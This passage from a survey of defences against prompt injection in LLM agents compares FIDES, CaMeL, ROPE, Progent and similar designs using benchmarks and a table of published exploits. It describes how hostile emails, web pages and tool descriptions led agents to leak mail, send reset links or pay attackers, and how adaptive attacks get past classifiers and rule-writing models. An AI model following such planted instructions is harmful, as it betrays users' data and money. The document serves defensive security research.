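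Some tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which makes the conversation untrusted and blocks the payment. In a few other tasks, the agent succeeded by luck. One user asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions. It judged a large transaction suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password, which the policy allowed because the agent had read nothing untrusted.

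The word "genuine" in the table reflects a judgement by Costa and colleagues. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, and 160 rather than 152 against the unprotected basic agent. The researchers inspected the successes by hand and discounted three kinds. In the first, the agent requested a forbidden action but the software refused to run it, so discounting these is fair. In the second, the policy allowed the attacker's action, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. In the third, the attacker only changed what the agent said, for example by making it recommend a particular hotel. An attacker would count the last two kinds as successes, so the zeros mean only that no attack did anything the policies were written to prevent.

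Costa and colleagues also used the benchmark's attacks to assign labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. An operator has no list of the fields attackers will use, and could mistakenly trust one that an attacker can write to. Testing with a fixed attack is less of a problem here than it was for classifiers, because rewording an email doesn't change its label.

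### Asking a person to endorse data

A policy check often fails even when nobody is attacking, and the agent then needs a person to approve the action or endorse the data. If the person endorses the data, the software changes its label from untrusted to trusted, and the agent can use it without asking again.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues added this option to FIDES in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Their example is an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item calls for a consequential action. If the agent simply reads the email, the user has to approve ten calls, but one approval is enough if the user endorses the email first.

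Their agent, Prudentia, also tells the planner model which rules apply to each tool and how the conversation is labelled. Before opening a variable, the planner model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. This discourages it from tainting the conversation unnecessarily.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing such agents with an unprotected one is misleading, because many real agents ask for approval before any consequential action. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the results were:

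| Agent | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On this measure, tracking information flow makes an agent more independent, because a call that passes the check doesn't need approval. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the tasks each completed (19.2 against 36.8). When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%).

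These comparisons assume that a person would recognise and reject any harmful request, but Kolluri and colleagues didn't test whether people do. Wrongly endorsing a hostile to-do list can also do more harm than wrongly approving a single call, because it lets the agent carry out everything on the list.

The counterpart for secrets is *declassification*, a decision to let more people read some data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of Prudentia because whether to release private information depends heavily on who will receive it and why. They preferred to ask about each call.

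### What the agent's choices reveal

Data can reach an observer in two ways. An *explicit flow* copies it, as when an agent pastes a bank balance into a message. An *implicit flow* reveals it through a decision that depends on it. Suppose a user asks an agent to post "Lunch is on me" in a public channel if the user's bank balance is above a certain amount. Anyone who knows about the request can learn something about the balance from whether the message appears, even though the message contains no financial information.

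*Noninterference* rules out both kinds of flow. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ when two sets of stored data differ only in their secrets, so that an outside observer can't tell them apart. A system satisfies noninterference if

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *run*(*d*₁) ≈ *run*(*d*₂)

Changing the secrets must not change anything the observer sees. The lunch announcement fails this test because a different balance could mean no message.

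FIDES guarantees a property called *explicit secrecy*, which covers only copying. Let *g* be the combined effect of the exact steps that the agent took when it started from *d*₁. The condition is then

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

This test replays the same steps with different secrets, even if the agent would have acted differently given them. When the test replays the lunch announcement with a smaller balance, the same words are posted, so the announcement passes.

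Costa and colleagues describe noninterference as stronger than explicit secrecy, which is fair when it comes to how much an observer can learn from decisions. But *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, shows that neither property implies the other. For example, a program that outputs a secret number if the number is zero, and otherwise outputs zero, satisfies noninterference because its output is always zero. It fails explicit secrecy because one of its branches copies the secret into the output.

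FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy because enforcing noninterference would prevent most useful work. Once an agent had read something secret, its next choice might depend on it, so the software would have to block nearly every later action that an outsider could see. An agent that had read a private email could no longer post anything in a public channel, even a message the user had dictated.

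Other practical systems make the same compromise, including TaintDroid, a tool that detects when phone apps send out private data. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially risky with malicious code, because its author can choose to leak data that way. A similar concern applies to an agent under an attacker's influence. The proof for FIDES also assumes that the model is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and it doesn't cover what an observer could infer from clues such as the timing of a call.

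### A language with a machine-checked theorem

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covered decisions as well as copying, for any agent a programmer might write. In 2026 they presented LLMbda, a small programming language for agents based on the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical model of computation. Every value has a label, and every operation carries labels forward. A program can also start a separate conversation with a model or clear the current one, so a programmer can build a two-model design, but the language doesn't require it.

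Their main theorem is a form of noninterference adapted to language models, which choose their words partly at random. It compares the probabilities of different results. Let *μ* and *ν* be the probabilities of what an observer sees in two cases that differ only in data hidden from that observer. If Δ is the statistical distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, a consequence of the theorem is

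Δ(*μ*, *ν*) ≤ ½(*div*(*μ*) + *div*(*ν*))

Here *div* is the probability that the program never finishes, for instance because a label check stops it. If both programs always finish, the observer sees the same probabilities for both. If each has a 2% chance of not finishing, the probabilities can differ by at most 0.02. The theorem therefore allows a program to leak a little through whether it finishes, as most guarantees of this kind do.

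Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The theorem applies to every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent runs. FIDES's proof covers one particular loop, and CaMeL has no comparable proof.

Their criticism of CaMeL starts from a problem that Denning described in 1976, crediting the computer scientist J. S. Fenton. In this short program, *a* is secret, and *b* and *c* start out public:

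```
b = False
c = False
if not a: c = True
if not c: b = True
```

Suppose the software updates a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to that variable. If *a* is true, the program skips the third line, so *c* stays false and public. The last line then sets *b* to true, and *b* stays public because the condition used only public data. If *a* is false, the third line makes *c* true and secret, so the program skips the last line and *b* stays false and public. Either way, *b* ends up equal to *a* but labeled public.

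Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter has this flaw because it updates labels only on the branch that the program takes. The same problem could arise in LLMbda when a program adds a message to its conversation, so LLMbda's interpreter stops any program that tries to add to a public conversation in a branch that depends on a secret condition.

Stopping a program can reveal one bit about a secret, because whether a policy blocks the program may depend on that secret. This matters if the program can try again. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels, so the loop can carry that bit into the next attempt. Over enough attempts, a program could reveal the whole secret.

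These are gaps in what CaMeL can guarantee, though an outsider may find them hard to exploit. CaMeL's planner writes the program without reading the outsider's email, so the outsider would first need another way to influence how the program branches.

Garby and colleagues object that FIDES deliberately ignores implicit flows and can let a policy accept short, constrained answers, such as a yes or no, from untrusted text. They grant that each choice is defensible, but say that someone reviewing a particular run can't tell whether an accepted answer was harmless or a real leak. Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo test doesn't settle this, because they left constrained answers out of it.

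In LLMbda, a programmer who wants to trust such an answer has to write an explicit endorsement, which a reviewer can find in the code. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data doesn't weaken the protection for secrets. Endorsement can still let an attacker's data into a payment, a risk the programmer accepts by endorsing the data.

### Two successes in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The planner model writes a program and tries it with simulated tools until it works. The agent runs the program on the benchmark's real data only after that, so the retries happen before the program has touched anything untrusted or secret.

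They paired 16 user tasks with 9 attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three models:

16 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 runs

Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 on the same pair. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner model endorsed the file in its program, so the payment passed the check. When Garby and colleagues removed the ability to endorse data and repeated the test with the other two models, no attack succeeded.

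Most of the 1,296 runs provide little evidence about the labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include, so planning before reading was normally enough to stop it. The other 47 pairs tested the labels more directly, and the attacks succeeded in 2 of their 423 runs.

Without attacks, Randori completed 75% of tasks with GPT-5.2, while CaMeL with its policy checks on completed 37.5%. The comparison favours Randori because its planner model can endorse data without asking anyone. Without endorsement, Randori completed 62.5% of tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Garby and colleagues also tested CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, and it again completed 37.5%. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so the size of Randori's advantage is uncertain.

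### Where the labels come from

A proof about how a system handles labels doesn't show that the labels are correct. An email's sender and recipients are a reasonable first guess at who may read it, but a recipient may have shared it more widely. A document from outside may arrive with no label. Costa and colleagues mention that an operator could mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no planted instructions in it, but the rest of the system would then be only as reliable as the classifier.

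Like the two-model designs, FIDES and Prudentia trust the user's request and the tool descriptions, so hostile text in either would enter the conversation as trusted. LLMbda lets a programmer label any input as untrusted, but the programmer has to know which inputs need that label. Garby and colleagues also rely on tool developers to label every source correctly and to add a check to every sensitive action.

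## Which published exploits would each design have stopped?

No design would have stopped every published exploit. Checking the requester's identity would have stopped the Instagram takeovers, which the other designs would have done little to prevent. Narrow permissions, a two-model split and information-flow control are more effective when a hostile document leads an agent to make a tool call. None of the four would reliably have stopped an attack whose only effect was a false answer.

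### Twelve attacks and four designs

The table below includes one attack not yet described, ShadowLeak. It targeted users who had connected Gmail to Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that investigates a question by browsing the web. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outsider's email led the agent to find sensitive mail and send it out through its own browsing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no known evidence of real victims.

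The columns stand for these designs:

- *Requester check*: the system looks up whether the verified person behind a request may take the action.
- *Narrow permissions*: the agent holds only the permissions its task needs, as in capability-based security.
- *Two models*: the planner model never reads outside text, and there are no further checks on data.
- *Information flow*: the software applies FIDES's rules before each tool call.

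"S" means a source states the verdict, either for that attack or for attacks of its kind. "I" means the verdict is an inference from published descriptions. Of the 48 verdicts, 41 are inferences, so the table is a reasoned estimate, not a set of test results. Each verdict applies only to the attack as published.

| Exploit | Requester check | Narrow permissions | Two models | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
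| Instagram takeovers | Stopped (S) | Stopped if the tool accepts no new address (I) | Not stopped (I) | Not stopped (I) |
| Quarkslab's medical assistant | Stopped (S) | Stopped if limited to the patient's own record (I) | Not stopped (I) | Not stopped (I) |
| EchoLeak | Not stopped (I) | Less data exposed (S) | Depends on what the answer may display (I) | Depends on where the check happens (I) |
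| ReLeak | Not stopped (I) | Less data exposed (I) | Depends on which exits are closed (I) | Depends on which exits are checked (I) |
| ShadowLeak | Not stopped (I) | Stopped if the agent can't open new addresses (I) | Stopped if the plan fixes the addresses (I) | Stopped (I) |
| SearchLeak | Not stopped (I) | Less data exposed (I) | Not stopped (I) | Not stopped (I) |
| Copilot Studio flaw | Stopped if the agent has only the sender's rights (I) | Stopped if the recipient is fixed (I) | Stopped if the recipient is fixed (I) | Stopped (I) |
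| SalesBleed | Stopped if the agent has only the sender's rights (I) | Stopped if the agent can't look up other deals (I) | Stopped if the plan has no such lookup (I) | Depends on which exits are checked (I) |
| Faked click in Claude for Chrome | Stopped if the software checks who clicked (I) | Less data exposed (I) | Not stopped (I) | Not stopped (I) |
| Invariant Labs' email test | Not stopped (I) | Stopped if the user's request must supply the recipient (I) | Not stopped (I) | Not covered (S) |
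| Fake documentation that sold a licence key | Not stopped (I) | Stopped if the task allows no payments (I) | Stopped if the plan has no payment (I) | Stopped (I) |
| Fake DeBank site | Not stopped (I) | Not stopped (S) | Not stopped (S) | Not stopped by default (S) |

The Copilot Studio flaw is one of the easier cases. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* says the data left through an email action connected to the agent. That is an ordinary tool call, which each design could refuse at some point. Adversa AI also says the existing controls detected the leak but did not block it.

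### When the attacker is the user

By default, Costa and colleagues label user messages as trusted, and in the Instagram takeovers the attackers were the users. If the attacker's message supplies both the request for a reset link and the address to send it to, the call passes FIDES's rule for consequential actions:

trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

FIDES allows other labels, so an operator could mark messages from the public as untrusted. The rule would then block the attacker's reset, but it would also block the real owner's, because both messages would have the same label. An integrity label records who may have influenced a request, but not whether that person owns the account.

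A confidentiality label could have stopped the takeovers of Meta accounts, but only as another form of requester check. The recovery system would have had to look up the email addresses already on the account and mark each reset link as readable only at those addresses. Sending the link to the attacker would then have broken the rule about permitted readers. Meta, in a notice quoted by SecurityWeek, blamed the takeovers on a failure to compare the requester's address with the registered one. Even with the label, FIDES's tested email policy would have let the link through, because it allows a message to an unpermitted reader if the call itself is trusted.

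The same assumption limits *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a newer defence. ROPE checks where each sensitive value in a tool call came from. Its ordinary rules accept any value that appears in the user's request, so they would have accepted a new address that an attacker typed in.

Narrow permissions would have helped if the reset tool had no address field and always sent messages to the address on file. According to SecurityWeek, the assistant was also supposed to verify that people owned their accounts, a decision it would not have made with a narrower tool.

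### When the answer carries the data out

EchoLeak leaked data through Copilot's answer, not through a tool call. FIDES normally applies its policies just before a tool runs, because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential. Used this way, FIDES would have labelled Copilot's answer correctly but still displayed it.

They also offer an alternative for systems in which replies can do harm. The software can check every action the planner chooses, including the final reply. Whether that would have stopped EchoLeak depends on who counts as a recipient. Let *S* be the people allowed to read the data and *R* those who would receive it. If the check counts only the employee who asked the question, then

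*R* = {employee} ⊆ *S*

and the reply passes, because the employee was allowed to read everything in it. The check has to count whoever receives the browser's request for the image as well. In EchoLeak that request went first to a Microsoft service, which relayed it to the attacker, so a rule that accepted Microsoft as a recipient would have passed it too.

The integrity rule, by contrast, would block too much. Once the model has read an outsider's email, its whole answer is untrusted, so a rule that blocked untrusted answers would stop Copilot from answering any question that drew on outside mail. The policy that Costa and colleagues tested on AgentDojo includes a narrower rule, which blocks a tool from sending a message that contains an untrusted link. If it were also applied to Copilot's replies, this rule would probably have stopped EchoLeak's image address without blocking ordinary answers.

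Reddy and Gujral propose acting earlier, by sorting Copilot's sources into levels of trust and drawing each answer from a single level. Copilot would use internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. They state that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects.

Reddy and Gujral's own comparison of defences is less favourable. They rate this kind of separation as effective against the mixing of outside and internal text, but ineffective against the final step, in which the data leaves without a click. Controls on what the browser may load do stop that step. The two judgements are compatible because separating the sources works only by keeping the hostile email out of the model's input. If the email gets in, the separation does not stop the data from leaving. One sentence in the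 paper refers to "our tests", but Reddy and Gujral label the comparison theoretical and say they ran no experiments, so it is best read as an argument.

ShadowLeak had the same aim as EchoLeak, but the agent sent the data out with its browsing tool. A FIDES-style check would have examined that call. The call was untrusted because the model had read the outsider's email, and the outside website was not authorized to receive the mail. The check would have had to run inside OpenAI's service. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from the service's own computers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and machines might have seen nothing.

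### When the tool's description is hostile

Invariant Labs planted a false rule about email in the description of a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Willison describes such attacks as confused deputy attacks.

FIDES would have applied its rules to this attack and let it through, because it treats tool descriptions as trusted. Every later request would then have counted as trusted, including the one that sent the user's message to the researchers.

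Relabelling the tool description as untrusted would not be practical, because the conversation would then be untrusted from its first step and the software would refuse every consequential action. FIDES can't hide a tool description in a variable, as it does an email, because the planner has to read the description to know how to call the tool. The two-model design has the same problem.

Checking a tool call's arguments works better here. The user had named one recipient, but the agent used an address that appeared only in the adding tool's description. IntentCap restricts what each source may supply. It lets a tool description determine the form of a valid call but not its recipient, so it should have refused the call. ROPE compares each address with the user's request, so it should also have caught the change.

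Ma and colleagues nevertheless exclude hostile tools and hostile descriptions from ROPE's guarantee. One good reason is that a tool's supplier controls more than its description. In Invariant Labs' other experiment, the agent passed the user's private login keys to the adding tool as an extra input. Checking the email recipient would not have stopped that leak. The operator would need to treat each outside tool as a recipient of whatever the agent gives it, and withhold any data the tool's supplier is not allowed to read.

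### When the only harm is a false statement

The fake DeBank site attack only required an agent to give its user a wrong answer. The agent searched the web, read a page and replied, and all of these actions could have been permitted. The false report on Project X causes the same kind of harm to a manager.

Costa and colleagues describe an email that causes an assistant to produce an empty summary. FIDES can prevent this only with its strictest rule, which also blocks accurate summaries of outside mail.

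ROPE's remaining failures show how much of the risk lies in this area. Ma and colleagues ran it against the standard attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, roughly 3,400 cases in all, and 51 succeeded:

- In 23 cases, the harm was entirely in the agent's reply to the user.
- In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate destination, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named.
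- In 7, the user had left a sensitive detail to be filled in from text an attacker could write.

The first two groups make up 86% of the successes, and in both the harm came from what the agent wrote. The numbers depend on which attacks the benchmarks contain, so they aren't an estimate of how common false answers are in real attacks. They do suggest which attacks are likely to still succeed once a system checks recipients and payees well.

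A label can still help the reader. Costa and colleagues suggest displaying it next to untrusted text, and Reddy and Gujral suggest a notice that an answer includes an external source. But an agent that mostly summarizes outside mail would show the notice on nearly everything, and users might soon ignore it. Independent evidence, such as the real DeBank site that Zscaler gave its models for comparison, is more useful. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more text that agents produce.

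### Four assumptions

Taken together, these cases show what the designs need in order to work.

Information-flow control depends most directly on the initial labels being correct, but CaMeL's tags and any rule about which sources may supply a payee also depend on this. If the software labels an attacker's text as the user's, it will apply the wrong rule to that text, even if its enforcement has no flaws.

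Each design protects only the channels its checks cover. A rule applied only before tool calls misses data that leaves in a reply. ReLeak is a harder case, because an operator who relied on Microsoft's description of Copilot's code interpreter would not have treated running code as a way to send data out. Ma and colleagues state a similar condition for ROPE, whose list of tools must include every tool that can change something and every argument that can cause harm. If the list omits an argument, the guarantee fails for that argument but still holds for the others.

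The two-model designs and FIDES depend most on the tools being trustworthy. Narrow permissions depend on this less, because an agent can't give a malicious tool anything the agent itself can't access.

Xiang and colleagues treat prompts from the operator and the user as trusted in system-level defences generally, which assumes that the text in a user's prompt comes from the user. Narisetty and colleagues note that this assumption fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text. In SearchLeak, the employee didn't have to paste anything, because part of a web link became the prompt. Varonis calls this technique "Parameter-to-Prompt Injection", and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attack worked without the victim typing a word.

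The requester check avoids most of these assumptions, but it still relies on the person who logged in having chosen the action, which was not the case in EchoLeak.

### Who decides where a text came from?

Under any of the rules about sources, a label determines what text can make an agent do. Marking a supplier's website as trusted may therefore let text on that site determine which account an agent pays. Whoever writes the labelling code grants authority, even if the job looks like routine data entry.

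Narisetty and colleagues call provenance, the record of where data came from, the "trusted computing base" of these defences, meaning the part that must work correctly for anything else to be secure. They found that every system they surveyed underspecifies how to assign provenance, leaving developers to decide which email header to believe, which passage of a document a label covers, and how to treat text from another agent. They also warn that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. The opposite default would be safer, because a missing label would then block legitimate work, which somebody would notice, instead of silently allowing an attack.

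Ma and colleagues separate two questions that a single "trusted" label runs together. One is whether anyone could have forged the origin, and the other is whether the user authorized that source for this task. A digitally signed advertisement has an origin nobody can forge, but the user never asked for its advice. ROPE requires both conditions, and accepts values from three places:

- the user's request and verified identity
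- a source the user named, if the platform can authenticate it
- the user's own records, such as a log of past payments

The platform still has to determine where each piece of text came from. A mail system can verify the sender's address on an email, whatever name appears in the text. A web page usually has no such verification, so ROPE treats the whole page as untrusted, even if the user named it. An order history mixes order numbers that the shop generated with product descriptions that sellers wrote, and only the numbers count as the user's own record.

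Labels can also go wrong after a system assigns them correctly. Suppose an agent copies an account number from a stranger's invoice into the user's list of saved payees. If software treats that list as the user's own record, the stranger's number becomes trusted the next time the agent reads it. ROPE prevents this by checking values when the agent writes them. If *m* is the rule for writing to a record, *m*′ is the rule for using the record later, and *Adm* is the set of values that a rule admits, ROPE requires

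*Adm*(*m*) ⊆ *Adm*(*m*′)

The agent may save a value only if the later rule would have accepted it directly.

ROPE uses a language model to decide from the user's request which sources the user meant to authorize. That model never reads outside text, but it can authorize too much. Over 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened 2 default rules and Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with Opus and 5.8% with Gemini. When Ma and colleagues stopped the models from loosening any defaults, no attack succeeded with either, though the agent completed fewer tasks.

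A program can't make some of these decisions safely on its own. In one ROPE test without any attack, a user asked an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused. A forged number would have come from the same page, so ROPE would have refused that too. A person has to vouch for the number. The operator could register the electricity company's account in advance or ask the user to confirm it.

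### Where the designs overlap

A strict two-model split can make some policy checks unnecessary. Costa and colleagues tested a version of FIDES whose planner could pass hidden text between tools but not read it. None of AgentDojo's attacks genuinely succeeded against it, even with the policy checks off. It completed an average of about 46% of ordinary tasks with the checks on or off. The checks therefore matter most when the planner can read hidden text, as in the full version of FIDES.

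Checks on data are still useful with a strict split, because a malicious document can supply the wrong address for a planned email. Most of AgentDojo's fixed attacks are designed to add actions, so they don't test this weakness thoroughly.

Narrow permissions can likewise replace a confidentiality label in simple cases. If the Project X agent can write only to the manager, the operator doesn't need a label to keep its mail from a stranger. A label becomes useful when the manager is allowed to read only some of the emails, or when an agent writes to many people and the operator can't fix the recipients in advance.

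The requester check and the defences against planted text can rarely replace each other. A public support assistant needs the requester check first, because its users are strangers. If it also reads attachments or web pages, it needs protection from their contents too. The Copilot Studio and Salesforce agents, which took input from public forms, are a partial exception, because an agent with only the rights of the person who filled in the form could not have read other customers' records, whatever the form contained. The company would then have to do any work that needs those records in a separate step.

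Checking the names and arguments of tool calls also doesn't establish where an argument came from. Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent can restrict a payment tool to certain arguments but doesn't track their origin. A monitor that observes only tool inputs and outputs can't trace how the model turned a stranger's text into a payee. ROPE ignores the model's reasoning and checks whether the exact value occurs in an accepted source. This prevents an attacker from introducing a new payee, but the attacker may still steer the agent to the wrong payee among those already in the user's records.

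## Do the designs withstand attackers who know them, and what do they cost?

Designs that enforce rules outside the model have held up well in the few published adaptive tests, but the attacks in those tests were weaker than the ones that broke most classifiers. Some of these designs also complete almost none of the tasks that force an agent to change its plan midway. On other tasks, the designs need extra computation, hand-written labels and people to approve exceptions.

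### Why a rule may be harder to beat than a classifier

Most of twelve published defences looked strong against fixed attacks, but not once attackers could adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the published evidence for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent also comes from fixed attacks, so a near-zero attack success rate is weak evidence that a design would withstand an attacker who has studied it.

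There is still some reason to expect a better outcome this time, because the rules check the tool call rather than the wording of an email. An attacker who keeps rewording an email may find a version that gets past a classifier. But if a rule allows mail only to the manager, no wording will get a message to a stranger.

An attacker who knows the rule has to look for a weakness elsewhere. Some designs let a model make part of the decision, and the attacker might target that model. In Progent, for example, the model proposes changes to its own rules. The attacker might also get a false label onto a piece of text or deceive the person who approves exceptions.

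The simplest weakness is a policy that permits a harmful action. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks a banking agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, and the agent looks up the price on the web. CaMeL's payment policy checks the source of the recipient but not the source of the amount, so a hostile page could inflate the payment. The same policy would block payment of a genuine bill if the payee's details were in an email.

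### The independent test of Progent

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model both acted as the agent and wrote Progent's rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three simulated workplaces, paired each task with every attack for its workplace, and ran the whole test three times. Their adapted attack targeted the model that updates the rules.

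| Workplace | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

We can't tell from the office results whether Progent works, because the agent ignored the planted instructions even without a defence. The other results rest on few successful attacks. Judging by the percentages, adapting the attack raised the number of successes in banking from 4 to 8 out of 216 attempts and lowered it in Slack from 13 to 5 out of 120. The drop in Slack accounts for the fall in the mean success rate.

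Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the request as harmless also made the agent less likely to act on it, so the low figure may be due to a weak attack as much as to a strong defence. They tested one weak model with one attack template. They did not try an attack limited to permitted actions or one that exploits the model's internal workings. LaunchSafe builds security tools on this kind of design, so it has an interest in the result.

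Progent's designers earlier attacked their own system with GPT-4o as the agent, and succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. The two tests produced consistent results, but both focused on the model that updates the rules.

### Attacks that improve with feedback

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that rewrites its attacks for each agent and defence. A second model proposes a new version of an attack, receives only its success rate, and tries again, up to six times. The paper tests ten defences with five main models.

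On GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. Against PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every standard attack, they succeeded 28.0% of the time. Rewriting the attacks did not raise their success rate against Progent, though 7.7% of them still worked.

The attacks were more successful against DRIFT, which plans the task in advance and uses a model to judge departures from the plan. Their success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues say their method generally works better against defences in which a model makes decisions while the agent runs. They found CaMeL the most effective defence overall. They argue that rewording can't defeat CaMeL or ROPE if the policies are correct, because both check where data came from.

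Ma was also the lead designer of ROPE, so its good results in this benchmark need independent confirmation.

AutoDojo's attacker adapts but isn't told which defence it faces. To test whether more information would help, Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model the scores from PIGuard, a classifier, and the reason each attempt had failed. The attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it wrote text that passed the classifier but no longer steered the agent. Narisetty and colleagues may have seen the same effect with Progent. Skilled human attackers have managed to get past classifiers and still steer the agent, so these results don't show how a determined expert would fare against a rule.

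The published attack success rates for Progent and DRIFT are also probably too low. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against versions of these defences that used a cheaper supporting model, then measured the attacks' success against the versions that used GPT-4o.

The wording of the user's request mattered too. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much each left to outside text:

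- Some requests give the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user supplies.
- Some give the action but leave a detail to outside text, such as paying the bill in a named file.
- Some leave the action itself to outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

Rewritten attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request was fully specified and 54.2% of cases where the outside text chose the action, though the second figure comes from only 24 cases. Attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time for every kind of request. On many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, which protected the user but could keep the agent from finishing the task.

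### Tasks that don't fit the plan

*AgentDyn* measures how much useful work these restrictions prevent. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and includes a helpful instruction from outside, such as a request to log in before paying. The average task takes about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo.

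The table lists these results alongside the losses that Ma and colleagues measured on AgentDojo. The AgentDyn figures are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a specially trained model.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks lost on AgentDojo | Tasks completed on AgentDyn | Attack success on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Progent | At most 7 percentage points | 6.7% | 1.7% |
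| DRIFT | 18 points on GPT-4o-mini, 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | The largest loss on four of five models | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | A quarter to a half | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | Not tested | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL's attack success rate of zero on AgentDyn is not evidence of security, because the agent completed no tasks either. CaMeL relies on a program written in advance, and no such program could finish these tasks. AgentDyn gives agents about 33 tools on average, and Progent failed because the model that wrote its rules often left out tools the agent later needed. These omissions accumulated over long tasks until the rules blocked nearly everything useful.

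Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise in the table, but AgentDyn uses a fixed attack, and adaptive attackers had already beaten Meta SecAlign 96% of the time on another test. *AgentDyn* also acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the newest models, and it is mainly meant to measure lost work.

Two features of the test make those losses larger than many operators would see. Every task requires a change of plan, whereas few in AgentDojo do, and ordinary office work probably falls in between. The researchers also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL relies on confirmation when a policy blocks a useful action. In Ma and colleagues' own tests on AgentDyn, ROPE was the only defence that resisted the standard attacks without a large loss of useful work.

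### Computation and the work of writing rules

How much Progent reduces task completion depends heavily on the model that writes its rules. With GPT-4o writing them, Ma and colleagues measured a loss of no more than 7 percentage points on AgentDojo. With Qwen2.5-7B, Narisetty and colleagues found that task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The protected agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because Progent called a model to write the rules and again after tool calls.

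CaMeL used less than three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, but this figure can't be compared directly with a count of model calls, because calls vary in length. Neither measure includes the time people spend preparing the system.

That preparation differs between designs. Progent can have a model draft its rules, so an operator can add it to an existing agent fairly quickly and then deal with the drafting errors. CaMeL needs hand-written policies for each set of tools, which Ma and colleagues gave as a reason for not running it on AgentDyn. Information-flow control requires the operator to label every data source and decide what each sensitive tool may accept.

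### Counting the questions an agent asks

Kolluri and colleagues counted the tasks an agent finishes with a few approvals as well as those it finishes with none. Let *v*(*τ*) be the number of tool calls in a run *τ* that break the policy and therefore need approval. For a set of *n* tasks, the completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task is

*TCR@k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(*τ*) ≤ *k*) / *n*

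Earlier studies compared protected agents at *k* = 0 with unprotected agents with no limit on *k*, which made protection appear to prevent agents from completing up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo.

They also counted the approvals needed across all the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average. Adding labels and policy checks cut this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, needed about 17.

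On a second benchmark, WASP, agents used simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit to post comments or vote for posts. Prudentia needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent averaged between 1.0 and 3.65 per task, depending on the model and site. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. These tasks suit the design unusually well, because the agent can comment on a post without reading any untrusted text.

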